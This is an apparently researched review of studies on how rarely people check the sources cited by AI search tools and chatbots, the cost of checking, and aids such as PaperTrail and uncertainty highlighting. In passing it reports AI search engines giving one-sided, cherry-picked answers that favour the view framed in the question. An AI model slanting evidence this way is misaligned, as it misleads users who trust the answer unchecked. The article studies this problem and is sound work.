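Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, reconstructed ChatGPT sessions from the records of US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed a late-2024 experiment on *The Washington Post*'s website. Among readers who searched the newspaper's archive, a randomly chosen group saw an AI answer, with up to five cited articles, above the usual results.

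| Setting | What the researchers counted | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google AI Overviews | Visits that led to a click on a cited source | 1% |
| Wikipedia | Page views with a click on a reference | 0.29% |
| Wikipedia | Page views where the reader hovered over a footnote for more than a second | 1.4% |
| ChatGPT | Sessions with a visit to an outside website | 5.4% |
| *The Washington Post* | Searches followed by a click on a cited article | 14 points above the control group |
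| Trial by Ding and colleagues | Cited answers where the participant hovered over a link | 9.8% |
| Theta experiment by Kim and colleagues | Answers with links where the participant opened one | 26% |

The Google figure may be slightly too low, because Pew Research Center checked clicks against only the first three sources in each summary and collected the summaries in April, by which time some may have changed. But these problems are unlikely to have reduced a true figure of 10% to 1%.

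People who saw a summary were also less likely to click an ordinary search result (8% of visits, against 15% without a summary) and more likely to end their browsing session (26% against 16%). Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) later reanalysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and found that both differences remained after they allowed for the wording of the query and each person's habits. This doesn't establish that the summaries caused the differences, because people were not randomly assigned to see them.

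The ChatGPT figure is harder to interpret because it includes sessions in which ChatGPT never searched the web and so had no pages to cite. The rate for cited answers alone could be higher. For comparison, 31.1% of Google queries led to an outside visit. About three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded outside visit from it in ten months.

Readers of *The Washington Post* clicked far more often, probably because people who search a newspaper's archive want to read articles. Even there, the AI answers reduced clicks on the ordinary results by 21 points, which was more than their citations gained.

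Wikipedia's readers check very little by these standards, but its references can still protect people who never open them, because an editor who finds a bad reference can correct the article for everyone. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, and if that person doesn't check it, probably nobody will.

### What a missing click means

Readers might leave a source unopened because they trust the answer, already know it is right, don't much care, or check the claim somewhere else. Lee and colleagues point out that a click is ambiguous too, since people may want to verify an answer, get more detail or fill a gap.

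Many clicks on Wikipedia references seem to come from curiosity rather than a wish to check the article. Piccardi and colleagues compared short and long articles on similar subjects and found that readers clicked references more than twice as often on the short ones. When an article grew substantially over six months, its click rate tended to fall. Readers also clicked more often on references with words like "obituary", "wife" and "daughter".

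Surveys suggest that people check AI answers more often than they click on citations, though still not very often. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite one survey in which fewer than a third of users said they regularly verified AI output, and another in which 66% of employees said they relied on it without checking. Some of the gap may come from people checking in other ways, such as a separate search, and some from people overstating how often they check.

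Rarely checking sources would be sensible if people still checked the answers that needed it. In Ryser and colleagues' survey of users in German-speaking countries, about 11% described adjusting their trust to the stakes. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%".

But people can't easily tell which answers are wrong before they check. In the Theta experiment, participants opened a source for 27% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones. Checking depended more on the person than on whether the answer was right. Of 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. The questions were deliberately hard, so few of those who didn't click can have known the answers already. They may not have cared about being right, since everyone was paid the same whether or not they answered correctly.

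People also seem to check less when they like the answer. In *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) watched 21 people use AI search in 90-minute video sessions. All had a PhD or were studying for one. Each used YouChat, Bing Copilot or Perplexity, and asked Google the same questions for comparison. Some questions were about their own field, and others were debate questions worded to match or oppose their views, such as why zoos should or should not exist.

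Participants opened an average of 0.48 sources in the AI search engine when the question's wording matched their own opinion, and 1.72 when it went against their opinion. The engines' answers tended to favor the view in the question, so participants checked least when a one-sided answer agreed with them. Some may have known those arguments already, but this is still when a cherry-picked answer is most likely to go unnoticed.

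The participants opened about one source per question in the AI search engines and about four in Google, partly because the AI engines displayed only four or five sources and cited about three. The researchers encouraged people to explore the results and open links, so these experts probably checked more than they would have at home. Even so, one admitted that "you see a citation, you assume it's a valid source".

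### What a check costs and what it can find

In the Theta experiment, participants spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they did not. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer about 13 percentage points more often than those who did not.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much checking it takes to avoid one wrong answer. Suppose that opening a source caused the whole 13-point difference, and that a model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong. Checking all 100 answers would take about 103 extra minutes and save the reader from 1.3 wrong answers, or one for every 80 minutes of work. It would also lead the reader to accept about six right answers that they would otherwise have rejected. Skipping the check is reasonable for trivia. Avoiding a wrong drug dose is well worth 80 minutes, but a reader would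 normally need to check only that answer.

In the study by Venkit and colleagues, 14 of the 21 experts complained that having to verify AI search answers gave them extra work. One said they would rather have gone straight to the website.

Quotations make sources easier to check. Menick and colleagues contrasted their model, GopherCite, with LaMDA, a Google dialogue model that supported its answers with a web address. A LaMDA user who wanted to check a claim had to open the page and find the relevant sentence, whereas GopherCite showed that sentence next to the claim.

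A quotation saves the reader time only if it is genuine. After its first stage of training, GopherCite's largest model copied quotations perfectly about 75% of the time without constraints on its output. The developers therefore restricted the output so that any text presented as a quotation had to match a retrieved page exactly. Without a guarantee like this, the reader has to open the page anyway to check that the words are there.

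In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) trained models to reproduce Wikipedia's wording from memory. They scored each answer by the share of its 25-character strings that appear in Wikipedia, and training raised the score of one Llama 2 model from 34.9% to 54.5%. They argue that readers who trust Wikipedia don't need to verify the matching text.

That argument is weaker for fragments than for whole sentences. One example is the correct statement that the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar "has won the award a record six times". If a model wrote the same words about Michael Jordan, who won it five times, most of the sentence would still match Wikipedia. A reader who skipped the matching text would miss the error.

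Even a complete and accurate quotation can mislead if the surrounding text changes its meaning. How much a reader can discover depends on how far they are willing to go:

| What the reader does | What this can expose | What it will miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looks at the web address | A site on the wrong subject | Anything about what the page contains |
| Reads the quotation beside the claim | A claim that the quotation doesn't support | Context left out of the quotation |
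| Reads the whole page | A quotation taken out of context | Evidence on other pages |
| Searches for other sources | A mistaken or cherry-picked source | Evidence that the search doesn't find |

By this measure, the hovering that Ding and colleagues counted as a check was the weakest kind, because it showed only the address.

Readers can't detect cherry-picking from the cited passage alone, though they sometimes can by reading more of the source. In the study by Venkit and colleagues, 19 of the 21 experts complained that the engines selected information one-sidedly. One had opened a source that gave both pros and cons, and found that the answer had used only the arguments that suited the question. Few people looking something up have all the advantages these experts had: time to read the pages, knowledge of the subject, and Google's results for the same question.

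Checking sources can also reveal a mistaken assumption that the answer never states. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. One question was how many grains of rice would end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong size of board, and a participant who had first accepted its answer noticed the mistake after checking sources. Participants checked sources in 30 cases, and in four of those they still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer.

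### Aids that show the evidence

Bing Copilot let people hover over a sentence to see its source, and participants in the study by Venkit and colleagues said this gave them a better idea of where each statement came from. Twelve of the 21 experts in the study had found citation formats a problem, and one said they didn't understand the citation numbers because they never used them at work. The study did not measure whether the hover display helped people reject wrong answers.

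Si and colleagues did measure this in their trial, where putting Wikipedia paragraphs on the page seemed to help a little.

*PaperTrail* splits an answer and its source papers into separate claims and matches them up. It marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support and lists claims in the papers that the answer leaves out. Listing these omissions makes it one of the few aids that could expose cherry-picking, at least within a fixed set of papers.

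Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested *PaperTrail* with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two texts written by a language model, one with *PaperTrail* and one with ordinary source citations. Participants could question a chatbot about the papers and had a suggested time of about 20 minutes per text.

| Average result | Ordinary citations | *PaperTrail* |
| --- | --- | --- |
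| Trust in the language model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the model's draft (1 = no changes) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the finished work (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The drops in trust and usability were statistically significant, but the differences in confidence and in how much participants edited the model's text were not. More than half of the participants mentioned the lack of time, and some complained that the system was slow. One wrote that they had depended on the AI more because of the time limit.

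*PaperTrail* therefore changed stated trust without visibly changing behaviour. It may have helped more than this suggests, because Martin-Boyle and colleagues counted how many words people changed, not how many errors they corrected. Removing one false claim barely changes the similarity score, far less than rewriting a correct paragraph does. One participant made no edits but had used the session to verify the model's responses.

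### Highlighting, warnings and contradictions

Other aids show readers where an answer may be wrong. In the experiments described in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, 2023), people researched and compared products faster with an AI search tool than with a traditional search engine, and their decisions were about as accurate when the tool's information was reliable. When the information was wrong, they tended to rely on it anyway.

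In a second experiment, participants who saw colour-coded highlighting on possibly incorrect information spotted wrong information substantially more often and made more accurate decisions. Li and Aral found that highlighting lowered trust in AI search, but this experiment shows it can also help people avoid mistakes.

The colours came from confidence estimates, so the method should work best when the system assigns low confidence to the statements it gets wrong. It would probably do little against a cherry-picked quotation, because a model can correctly assign high confidence to the statement that one trial found a benefit.

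Warnings and highlighting can also make people too cautious. *PaperTrail* and *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) both discuss such interventions. The second study tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain text, and responses that withheld the direct answer, using questions from a law-school admission test and numerical estimates. On the estimates, fewer people adopted the model's number outright when they saw a disclaimer or highlighting.

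Martin-Boyle and colleagues reviewed such experiments and concluded that a simple disclaimer that stays on the screen can be effective. Highlighting uncertain words and withholding the answer also reduced overreliance, but often slowed people down and did not reliably help them decide when to trust the model. Such aids may protect people from wrong answers partly by making them reject more answers overall, including right ones. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* also warns that results from one task may not carry over to another, and neither of its tasks involved checking a cited source.

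Showing people conflicting information gives them a more specific reason for doubt, although two-sided arguments and debates also made people reject more right answers.

For three of the 12 questions in the Theta experiment, the explanation of the wrong answer contradicted itself. One explanation said that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones.

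Kim and colleagues did not plant these contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. But 19 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta because it contradicted itself, which they could notice without opening a source. If developers train models to write more consistent explanations without making the answers more accurate, readers will lose this clue.
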